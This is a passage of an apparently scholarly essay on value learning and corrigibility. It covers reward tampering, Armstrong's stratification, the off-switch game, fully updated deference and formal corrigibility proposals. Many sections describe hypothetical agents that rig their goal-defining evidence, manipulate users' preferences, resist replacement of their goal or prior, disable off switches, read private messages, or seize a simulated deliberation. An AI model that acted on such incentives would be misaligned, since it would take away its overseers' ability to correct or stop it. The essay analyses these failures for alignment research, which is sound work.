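Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with three instructions about an envelope. Designers could tell the agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the one that someone will write there in an hour, or the one that someone would have written there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. They could instead define the goal by a program and data that they froze before the agent started.

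| What the goal depends on | Can the agent change the output? | Can it change its evidence about the output? |
|---|---|---|
| A program with all its data frozen | No | Yes, by running parts of the program or finding shortcuts |
| What someone wrote an hour ago | No | Yes, by opening the envelope or burning it |
| What someone will write in an hour | Yes | Yes |
| What someone would have written without the agent | No | Yes, by studying the writer |

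Each "no" in the table assumes that neither the program nor the writer has a model of the agent's decisions, which may not be true.

Christiano's simulated human, which he defines by detailed data about a real one, is close to the frozen case. Suppose the designers keep that data on a disk. If the agent edits the disk, running the program on the edited data would give a different result. But the agent's goal refers to the original data, so the agent has only damaged its own evidence. Similarly, an agent that forges a new sheet for the envelope from an hour ago knows the sheet is forged, so it learns nothing from it about what the first sheet contained.

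The date must stay fixed, though. Suppose the designers tell the agent every morning to follow whatever the envelope contained the night before. Each instruction refers to the past, but an agent that plans more than a day ahead can choose tomorrow's goal by changing what the envelope contains tonight.

Some facts about the future are as safe from an agent's influence as facts about the past. No present-day machine could do much to change where Jupiter's moons will be tomorrow night. But a future fact that carries information about human values will depend on people, and an agent that works among people can influence them. The agent can write the sheet itself for the envelope that someone will fill an hour from now. It can do the same in the last case, but it won't learn from its own note what would otherwise have been there.

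### Values as historical facts

One of Armstrong's critics thought designers would naturally choose a fact about the past. Their exchange began with the example of chocolate bars. Armstrong pointed out that an AI that only has to understand the phrase "chocolate bar" benefits from getting the meaning right. If its task is to make chocolate bars, and the designers left the definition incomplete, it benefits from choosing a definition that is easy to meet, such as any collection of more than one atom. It would keep an accurate concept of chocolate for other purposes, but wouldn't use that concept as its goal. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong argued that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent already has some values while it is learning others. Those values affect how willing it is to learn and whether it will try to manipulate the process.

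The critic replied, much as Christiano did about the delivery robot, that the most natural kind of value learning treats the true utility function and the definition of chocolate as historical facts, so the agent has nothing to gain by manipulating them. Armstrong answered that his method was meant to achieve exactly this, and that most proposals he had seen did not achieve it. Elsewhere he said that almost every learning process involving human interaction has the manipulation problem. He thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoided it in principle but not in practice.

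The formula for the delivery robot's goal, w = I_u × u + I_v × v, can't settle the dispute, because it looks the same however the switches I_u and I_v are defined. Armstrong remarked that these definitions contain all the details of the learning process, and that calling it a learning process doesn't make it unbiased. I_u might equal 1 if the user had decided on home delivery before the robot set out, if he says "home" when the robot asks, or if he would have said "home" to somebody else. Only the second definition gives the robot a reason to force the answer out of him. The critic is right that making the switch depend on a historical fact removes this motive. But Armstrong also seems right that writing down a goal with an unknown in it doesn't make the unknown a historical fact.

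### Building a goal from what would have happened

Armstrong called his method stratification. His post *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes an AI whose goal is either u or v. People have written one of the two on a piece of paper, which the AI will read in an hour to learn its goal. The AI can overwrite the paper before reading it.

The method can repair any learning process ρ, including one that the agent can rig:

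1. Choose a default policy π₀, such as staying switched off.
2. For each environment μ that the agent might be in, work out which histories would follow if it kept to π₀.
3. Find the goals that ρ would return after those histories, and weight them by the histories' probabilities.
4. Average the results over environments, using what the agent has actually observed to judge which environment it is in.

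The paper by Armstrong and colleagues gives a formula for steps 2 and 3. In the notation used earlier, it is

η₀(U | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × ρ(U | h)

The agent's real policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The comparison agent in the gridworld experiments used this construction.

For example, suppose the AI with the paper thinks there is an 80% chance that the paper names u and a 20% chance that it names v. The AI can achieve 2 by the standard of u or 10 by the standard of v, but not both. If its goal is whatever the paper names in an hour, it overwrites the paper with v and scores 10. If its goal is whatever the paper would have named had it done nothing, overwriting the paper doesn't change these probabilities, and pursuing v scores only 0.2 × 10 = 2. The AI therefore reads the paper and pursues whichever one it names, which scores 0.8 × 2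 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

The construction also prevents a stranger trick. The AI could buy a lottery ticket and resolve to write u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. If a method scored u using only the cases in which u ends up on the paper, the AI would have won the lottery in all of them, and u would seem very easy to achieve. Armstrong's method leaves the ticket's odds unchanged, because the lottery has no effect on the paper in a world where the AI does nothing.

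The agent never has to carry out its default policy, so that policy can be terrible. Armstrong considers a default of taking people apart to see what they prefer. If it is fairly clear that the agent would find that people object to this, it will leave them whole and estimate what it would have found. He also suggests that the default could be an outside event that prevents anyone from turning the agent on. The agent then wouldn't have to reason about making a different choice itself.

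Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in this construction over inferring the user's intended goal directly. The agent never observes the intended goal, so designers have to supply the evidence model for it. But the agent can learn to predict users' responses by watching them. In their world of rocks and diamonds, the default policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects reward functions can predict that he would have changed the rule to favour diamonds, and it collects diamonds without waiting for him. This works if people respond in stable ways that the agent can learn and would respond the same way in the world that didn't happen.

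### What the construction costs

The first drawback is that someone must define the terms. Armstrong and colleagues note that if the goal is what a parent would have said when asked, "asking" and "parent" need definitions. The default policy needs one too. "Do nothing" is clear enough for a program that sends no output, but less clear for a robot carrying a tray or a system that already runs part of a hospital.

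A second drawback is that the agent ignores people who change their minds because of something it did. It follows only changes that would also have happened under the default policy. Armstrong's post raises the awkward case in which people rewrite the goal only because they have seen the AI behaving badly. The AI still pursues the goal they would have written if it had done nothing.

To deal with this, the agent would have to distinguish people who learn from it from people whom it has manipulated. Armstrong doubts that anyone can do so from a causal diagram alone, since in both cases an arrow runs from the agent's action to the person's opinion. A reader proposed a test in the comments on the post. Suppose that, without interference, people's beliefs about the right goal would gradually settle on some answer u*. The AI helps them learn if its action makes them more confident in u* at a given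 time than they would have been had it done nothing. Under this test, the AI can only help people reach u* sooner. After talking to Armstrong, the reader realised that Armstrong wanted people to learn from the AI and settle on a different and better answer, which the reader wasn't sure was desirable. The test also doesn't account for manipulation by anyone other than the AI, and gives no result if humanity would have died out without it.

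The agent must also reason well about a world that never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the assassination of President Kennedy to show what is special about such reasoning. Somebody shot him, so if Oswald didn't, someone else did. But as far as anyone knows, Oswald acted alone, so it's false that if he hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have. The agent needs the second kind of judgment. It knows that people turned it on, so it can't find the answer by updating on the supposition that they didn't.

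Philosophers disagree about how these judgments work. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world in which the engineer left the switch alone must either break a law or have a different past all the way back. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points out that standard theories must accept one or the other, though neither seems right, and outlines a theory that avoids both. The dispute has some bearing on the envelope, because if the past would have been different, the writer might have been different too.

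A practical difficulty seems more serious. The agent can't check its estimate, because nobody will ever open the envelope from the world without the agent. After an hour the two worlds may be similar, but after ten years of work by a powerful agent, the people in them could differ in almost every way. Even an hour can matter, because in the world without the agent, engineers who press the switch and find that nothing happens may spend the hour looking for the fault and leave the envelope empty.

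### A copy of the agent inside the computation

In the examples so far, the agent has been separate from the computation that defines its goal. Abram Demski, who studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, described a case in which the agent also appears inside that computation.

Demski imagines an AI that wants to do what an idealised human society would decide on after deliberating under good conditions, much as in coherent extrapolated volition. The AI can't simulate such a society, so it has to estimate the verdict. It works out that the society would contain an exact copy of the AI. The imagined people might, for instance, realise that they exist only to make decisions about the real world, and simulate that world, including the AI, to learn more about what they are deciding. Suppose the copy could break out of this simulation and take control of the deliberation. The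 AI and its copy run the same program and face what looks like the same situation, so they decide alike. If the AI decided to take control, its copy would too, and would make the society's verdict whatever is easiest to satisfy.

P(U | π) varies with π even though no signal passes from the AI to the imagined society and all of the computation's data may have been frozen years earlier, so the last step of the derivation fails. To use invented figures, suppose the society, left alone, has a 30% chance of choosing an easy goal, which the AI can satisfy to a value of 10, and a 70% chance of choosing a hard one, which it can satisfy to a value of 4. Leaving the society alone scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, while taking control and making it choose the easy goal scores 10.

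Whether the AI counts the 10 depends on its decision theory. An AI that follows evidential decision theory takes control, because its decision to do so is excellent evidence that its copy does the same. An AI that follows causal decision theory rates an act by what the act would cause. If it is sure it is the original, its acts cause nothing inside the imagined society, so it treats the odds of 30% and 70% as fixed and has no reason to interfere.

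Demski's proposed remedy resembles the causal answer. The AI should choose as though its decisions affected only the real world and not its own utility function. The imagined society could then build as many copies of the AI as it liked. Designers could instead try to ensure that the society never builds one, but the AI's safety would then depend on what imagined people do.

Giving the AI causal decision theory may not be enough. If the copy's situation looks exactly like the original's, the AI can't be sure which one it is. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. If it is the copy, taking control would cause the verdict to change, so it would value the attempt at about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.8 = 7.9, which is still more than 5.8. The design therefore has to include an explicit instruction to ignore this influence.

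There are good grounds for Demski's doubts about the remedy. One is that agents often lose by ignoring what their decisions are evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers someone a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. If it predicted that the person would take only the closed box, it has already put $1 million inside. If its predictions are right 75% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $750,000 on average, and people who take both receive $251,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't affect what is already in the box. An AI could follow Demski's rule about its own goal and still reason evidentially about everything else, but its designers would need to justify treating the two differently.

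The rule also holds some probabilities fixed, and it's unclear where they should come from. If the verdict depends on what the copy does, the AI can't estimate the verdict without assuming something about the copy. The obvious assumption is that the copy does nothing, which would apply Armstrong's default policy inside the computation. The goal would become "what the society would decide if any copy of me in it did nothing". Someone would then have to define what counts as a copy. A slightly different program that nearly always reaches the same decisions would cause the same problem, as would a person in the society who is good at predicting the AI.

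The envelope from an hour ago has the same weakness. If the writer ran a copy of the agent's program to see how it would behave and chose the goal accordingly, the contents depend on the agent's policy even though they were written in the past. Designers can easily avoid this with a real envelope by not consulting such a copy. It is harder to be sure that an idealised society with unlimited time and computing power wouldn't consult one.

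### People who change because of the agent

All of this assumes that there is something definite for the envelope to record. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI that serves them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time after, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trying to maximise her future satisfaction may find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

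In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100. After he becomes a believer, he rates it at 100 and wants the AI to continue even if he later stops believing. If an AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment and plans more than two steps ahead, it accepts the initial loss and converts him. His later preferences are like the envelope that someone will fill in an hour from now, because the AI can influence them before they are set.

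The obvious response is to use the preferences Bob had at the start. This protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer and then happens to lose interest, the AI will try to convert him again. Fixing the reference date also doesn't ensure that the AI leaves people's preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and so changes his preferences without aiming to, because he finds that he hates the life. The AI keeps pushing him to continue because it is still acting on his original preferences.

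Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition among the designs with this flaw. They call its goal a "privileged reward", meaning a standard that the designers regard as correct whatever the person wants at the time. The poet example is a stronger objection to using someone's raw preferences on a particular day than to using an idealised standard. He might not have wanted to be a poet if he had known what it would be like, and an extrapolation of his wishes is supposed to allow for that. Even so, although a fixed referent removes the agent's reason to change what counts as its goal, the agent may still have reasons to change people.

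One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare closely resembles the counterfactual construction. Under this objective, the AI evaluates each moment by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing. If Alice would have given up her diet anyway, the AI accepts this, but it gets no credit for talking her out of it. The AI also can't rely on people's own judgment that it has improved them, which is a serious drawback in a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The objective depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning, and it can still lead the AI to push the poet into poetry.

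Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which the AI may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Sceptical Bob and believing Bob disagree about everything the AI could do, so it does nothing. Each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

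Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would often recommend inaction, and that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever anyone intends. They would let an AI pursue an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One limit, "reflective endorsement", requires the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences, to stay below a set level. Believing Bob would pass this test easily, since he is glad that the AI converted him. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation. Without that limit, their test would reward an agent for converting people as long as they ended up content.

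They also challenge the idea that values are historical facts. Drawing on decades of psychology, they argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. If preferences are constructed this way, an agent that asks its user a question may help create the answer, even if its motives are honest.

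People's preferences also change when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often in the harder cases. Some participants seemed to simplify their rule as they went on, considering fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the person changed.

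### Whose preferences, and when

These findings make it harder to choose a referent, but they don't rule one out. A computation can have a definite output even if the people it describes have not yet made up their minds. It could start from data about them at a date before the agent began to act, then simulate the discussion and experience through which they would form their values. In an online discussion of Armstrong's work, one participant distinguished everyday values, such as having a nice time, from values about how the universe should be in the long run. Everyday values may well exist already, but the long-run values would exist only at the end of a long process of reflection, which the computation would simulate.

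The designers would have to choose that process, and their choice could affect the result. If the order of questions changes what people conclude, the designers have to choose an order or average over many. Averaging is reasonable if a participant in the kidney study answered at random when tired, but if the participant had reconsidered and adopted a different rule, averaging would mix their considered view with one they had rejected. A record of choices alone doesn't show which of these happened.

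It is safest to define the goal by Alice's preferences at a date before the agent began to act, because the agent can influence her later preferences, and counterfactual ones are hard to estimate. The agent may still have reason to respond when she changes her mind. If her earlier values include the view that people should be free to reconsider, then following those values means taking her later request seriously.

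This moves the difficulty from the referent to the values. If Alice's frozen values amount to "give me whatever I want at the time", the agent can't alter them, but it has a reason to make her want things that are easy to provide. Those values would have to specify which ways of changing her mind are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues found that changing the story in Bob's case, while keeping the mathematics the same, could make the AI's influence seem desirable. Since the structure of the situation doesn't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, the agent would have to learn the distinction from what people think about persuasion and manipulation.

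## What the agent still resists: changes to its definition and its prior

Designers who define an agent's goal as the output of a fixed computation C may choose the wrong computation. They might make a mistake in the code or wrongly believe that C captures what people want. If they discover the error after switching the agent on, they will want to replace C. The agent will usually have a reason to stop them, because it is trying to achieve whatever C returns, and a version of itself that pursued something else would probably achieve less of that.

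Suppose the agent expects to score 10, as measured by C's output, if nobody interferes. Its designers want to replace C with C*, the computation they meant to write, and the agent expects that it would then score only 3 by the same measure. It therefore counts the replacement as a loss of 7. The agent may understand that its designers chose C by mistake, but this doesn't affect the score unless C gives weight to what the designers meant.

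In the envelope analogy, the agent would rather keep the original sheet, because a new one from the designers can't change what was written on the original any more than a forgery can.

### Two kinds of lock-in

An agent whose current and future estimates agree has no reason to avoid learning what C returns. But it still has a reason to keep people from changing which computation its goal refers to, because it judges plans by V, the function the designers want to change. V also depends on the agent's prior and evidence model, so the agent has a reason to protect those too.

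Suppose the delivery robot's designers meant to give the home a prior probability of 0.1 and typed 0.9. They can correct the robot by telling it that the office is far more likely, but only if its evidence model treats their statements as informative. In that case, it will update and be better off by its own standard. If they overwrite the number instead, and its evidence model gives such edits no weight, the robot foresees that it will go to the office. It thinks the office is right with probability 0.1 and the home with probability 0.9, so it would give up as much as 0.8 to prevent the edit.

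Evidence models can be wrong in subtler ways. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build a shape together out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person chooses at random among the moves that would be best for someone working alone. Under that assumption, someone who wants the first shape always places a block at the side, and someone who wants the second does so half the time. The robot therefore treats a block at the side as only twice as likely under the first shape as under the second.

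If the person starts at the side, a robot that began more than two-thirds confident of the mixed shape still thinks it more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot takes that as proof of the mixed shape and puts its block at the side. The person gets the mixed shape either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what they reveal. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would start on top to leave no doubt, so this robot infers the side-only shape from a block at the side. They prove that this works for perfectly rational players in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the players' reward.

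The original robot would object to this improvement because it can only judge the change by the evidence model it has. In an example with constructed figures, each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, and the robot gives the mixed shape a probability of 75%. It expects to score 1.5 if it keeps its model and 1.25 if someone installs the better one. It expects the lower score because it thinks that half the people who want the mixed shape will start at the side, and that the new model would misread them. If people really do signal, the old model scores 1.5 on average and the new one scores 2.

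### The off-switch game

Perhaps an agent that is unsure of its goal would at least let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether it would be good for the human it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the action doesn't happen.

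Suppose, for illustration, that the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot waits because it expects the human's decision to reflect the action's value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and strictly better when the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. They compare this to Good's result about free information. At 99% confidence, though, acting is worth 1.96 and waiting 1.98, so the advantage has almost gone. If the human also makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth

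0.99 × 0.95 × 2 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 2 = 1.88

and the robot acts alone.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Waiting for a human who is always right | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 95% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

If p is the robot's confidence and e is the human's error rate, acting is worth 2(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 2(p − e). The robot therefore prefers to wait when it thinks its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than e.

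The robot in the bottom row is willing to hear the human's opinion and resists only giving the human the final say. If the human said "stop", the robot's confidence would fall from 99% to about 84%, and it would go ahead anyway. An agent can therefore avoid lock-in of its estimate and still be impossible to stop.

Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

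Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions track the action's value. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

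Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot becomes less useful if its designers make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the true Bayesian posterior, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Waiting for a human's decision may not be worthwhile, even if the human never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that can run code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, the assistant knows which system the code was written for, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running code for the old system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and -1 on the new one. Running code for the new system has a payoff of 5 on the new system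 and -5 on the old one.

If the assistant always waits, the user's best response is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, it could always defer without lowering the average payoff. Garber and colleagues also find that a partial remedy, such as giving the user more information, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

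### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

In the constructed example, suppose the robot is 60% confident and can study the human until it judges the action with a 1% error rate. Disabling the switch and studying the human is worth 2 × (0.6 − 0.01) = 1.18, while waiting for the human, who errs 5% of the time, is worth 1.10. So the robot will disable its switch, even though it is very uncertain now and would defer if it had to decide at once.

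Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this as a general objection to relying on uncertainty. *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the example of telling an AI to accept shutdown because people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. The AI would do better to learn the goal by observing people and then pursue it alone. An AI that foresees this will resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

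The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that considers three goals equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which leaves only red paperclips and yellow staples as possible goals. If the AI guesses, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. It should let the humans take over if they would get more than half the value, as measured by the correct goal. But it could get nearly all the value by refusing to switch off and finding out which of the two goals is correct.

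Designers might try to prevent this by giving the AI a goal that it can't fully learn from human behaviour. *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why that is difficult. The AI has reason to defer to people only if their behaviour is connected with the correct goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If there is no such connection, it has no reason to defer, and once it has learned all it can, it will maximise the average of the goals that remain.

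This is consistent with the fixed-referent argument, since the AI still wants its estimate to improve. If C is the right computation, further learning brings the AI closer to what people want, so they lose little when it stops deferring to them. If C is wrong, further learning brings the AI closer to the wrong goal, and it has the least reason to let people use the switch just when they most need it.

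### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey worked out what happens when designers make an error in the part of an assistance game that the robot assumes is correct. In an assistance game, a robot shares a person's payoff, but only the person knows the goal. The goal in Carey's games depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot's prior over θ is correct. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

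There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the action whatever the person says. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot values shutting down at 0. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the robot causes a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The remaining cases yield a gain of at most 2, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected result.

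The robot's estimate of θ is not locked in, so it can keep learning, but learning makes the outcome worse. The more convinced it becomes that θ is 1, the more it values the action that leaves people 50 worse off. Carey notes that a wrong prior, which evidence may never correct, can cause the same kind of failure.

Carey then considers a robot whose programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command. The person can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it disobeys, for an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the switch operates. If the designers reward it heavily for shutting down, even a correctly programmed robot will switch itself off and do nothing useful. If shutting down brings the same reward as continuing, the robot is almost indifferent between the two, and even a tiny gain from bypassing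 the switch is enough to make it do so.

One safeguard, from Smitha Milli and colleagues, has the robot follow orders for a while and check how well its model predicts them. If the model does badly, the robot goes on obeying. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The model predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the check and then performs the bad action every time. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need to have no reason to remove the module.

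### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, replied to the objection in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that the paperclip example works only because somebody gave the AI a prior that rules out everything except office supplies. An AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more while it was uncertain. He saw no problem with letting the AI continue if its next step was only to keep observing and this was guaranteed to be harmless. If the step might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the AI would have a reason to ask first.

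A broad prior gives the agent some protection. Suppose an action is worth +2 under candidate goals with a total probability of 99%, but −1,000 under the true goal, which has a probability of 1%. The expected value is 1.98 − 10, or about −8, so the agent won't act before learning more. This protection fails if the prior leaves out the true goal or the agent's evidence wrongly rules it out.

Russell is also right that deference should fade as an agent's knowledge becomes accurate. In the table, a robot that is right 99% of the time would do worse if it obeyed a human who errs 5% of the time. But the robot can't tell from its own confidence whether it is that accurate.

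Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. He thought that any learning rule that people currently know how to state would leave the AI's average goal far from human values. Russell suggested that a goal only 0.1% off would still give people 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is true if the 0.1% measures the loss in the result, but it is less reassuring if it measures how far the goal's description is from people's values, because a description that leaves out one important thing could still lead to a disaster. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

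*AssistanceZero* (2025) has since shown that assistance games can involve very large sets of goals, using an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. But even a set that large can omit what a user wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that AI agents might not defer because they might not value learning, and that even agents that do value it can't be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

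### What the agent will do to find out

An agent with a fixed referent no longer has a reason to avoid evidence about its goal, but it may have a strong reason to seek it. In the constructed example, the robot that is 60% confident expects a payoff of 0.4 if it acts at once and 1.2 if it first learns for certain whether the action is good, so the information raises its expected payoff by 0.8. Suppose it could get this information by reading someone's private messages, and that doing so would reduce its payoff by 1 if such intrusions are wrong according to C's output, and by nothing otherwise. It will read them unless it already thinks the chance that they are wrong is more than 80%.

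The robot has less reason to read the messages if it has a harmless alternative. If it can ask someone whose answers are right 95% of the time, it can already get 1.10, and reading them would add only 0.10. It will then not read them if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that C objects. Designers can therefore reduce this incentive by making honest answers easy to get.

The stakes matter too. If the action is worth +200 or −200 and prying still subtracts only 1, removing the last 5% of error is worth 10, so the robot will read the messages even if it is certain that doing so is wrong according to C. An agent that makes very large decisions will respect people's privacy only if the penalty for intrusion in C is correspondingly large, or if C rules intrusion out entirely.

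The same incentive can also make an agent careful. *Problem of fully updated deference* suggests that if designers had the right rule for learning goals, they could tell a young AI that the universe is fragile and that the AI would do much better after another month of learning. The AI would then avoid drastic actions to keep its options open.

### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Some recent work tries to make agents accept correction without relying on the agents' doubts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. By these criteria, a corrigible agent should shut down when asked, avoid interfering with its off switch or pressing it, build only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi argues that no single reward function can satisfy all the criteria in every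 environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to rewrite its rewards, and catastrophes that its reward function mistakenly favours.

Nayebi's agent instead has five separate scores, which reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. With these scores, the robot that is 99% confident still waits for the human who errs 5% of the time, and loses 0.08 by waiting.

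The priorities also reduce the damage from errors. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

C_Δ × (planning error + 4 × modelling error)

where C_Δ is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. A sign error like Carey's in the task score does little harm to this guarantee, because that score can have a very small weight. The same error in the score for waiting makes the bound greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. The designers still have to define something correctly, but it is much less than the whole of human values.

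The guarantee for many rounds covers only agents that care little about the future. It requires each safety margin to exceed an amount that grows with how much the agent cares about future rounds. Because the weights must be in descending order, the margin for avoiding irreversible effects can be large enough only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before.

A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, had a related worry that an agent that looks ahead and puts one score strictly first will spend all its effort on tiny improvements to that score. Nayebi replied that the safety scores are tests of the current step, which the agent can pass just by waiting. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that really was so short-sighted about those scores.

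Other designs combine uncertainty with strict priorities or remove the agent's preferences about shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI must represent uncertainty to defer to people, and that it also needs utilities with strict priorities. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective.

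Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that fixes of this kind greatly reduce performance, and that the argument that they are needed is incomplete. An agent may have several final goals, and its respect for people's preferences could outweigh its interest in staying on. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when asked.

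The argument about replacing C has a limit. If, according to C's output, designers should be free to replace C, the agent can let them, even though the replacement will specify a different goal. But designers who rely on this must get that part of C right the first time. They must also make sure that the agent doesn't manipulate them into requesting a replacement or into not requesting one.

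## Learners that do not follow Bayes' rule

The argument that an agent's current and future estimates agree assumes that the agent updates a single joint distribution by Bayes' rule. An agent can't do this with its beliefs about a computation too large for anyone to run.

### Probabilities for an unfinished computation

Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty, such as giving equal probability to each of the ten possible values of the thousandth decimal digit of the square root of 7. If one statement logically implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. The rules of arithmetic imply what the digit is, so anyone certain of those rules must give the correct digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. The same reasoning applies to the output of any program that eventually finishes. An agent that obeys the standard axioms and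 knows which computation C defines its goal must therefore already be certain of C's output.

The derivation holds trivially for such an agent, since it has nothing left to learn. The agent with the envelope still has something to learn, because what somebody wrote on a sheet of paper doesn't follow from arithmetic. When a computation defines the goal, the agent needs to be able to assign probabilities before it has worked out everything its knowledge implies.

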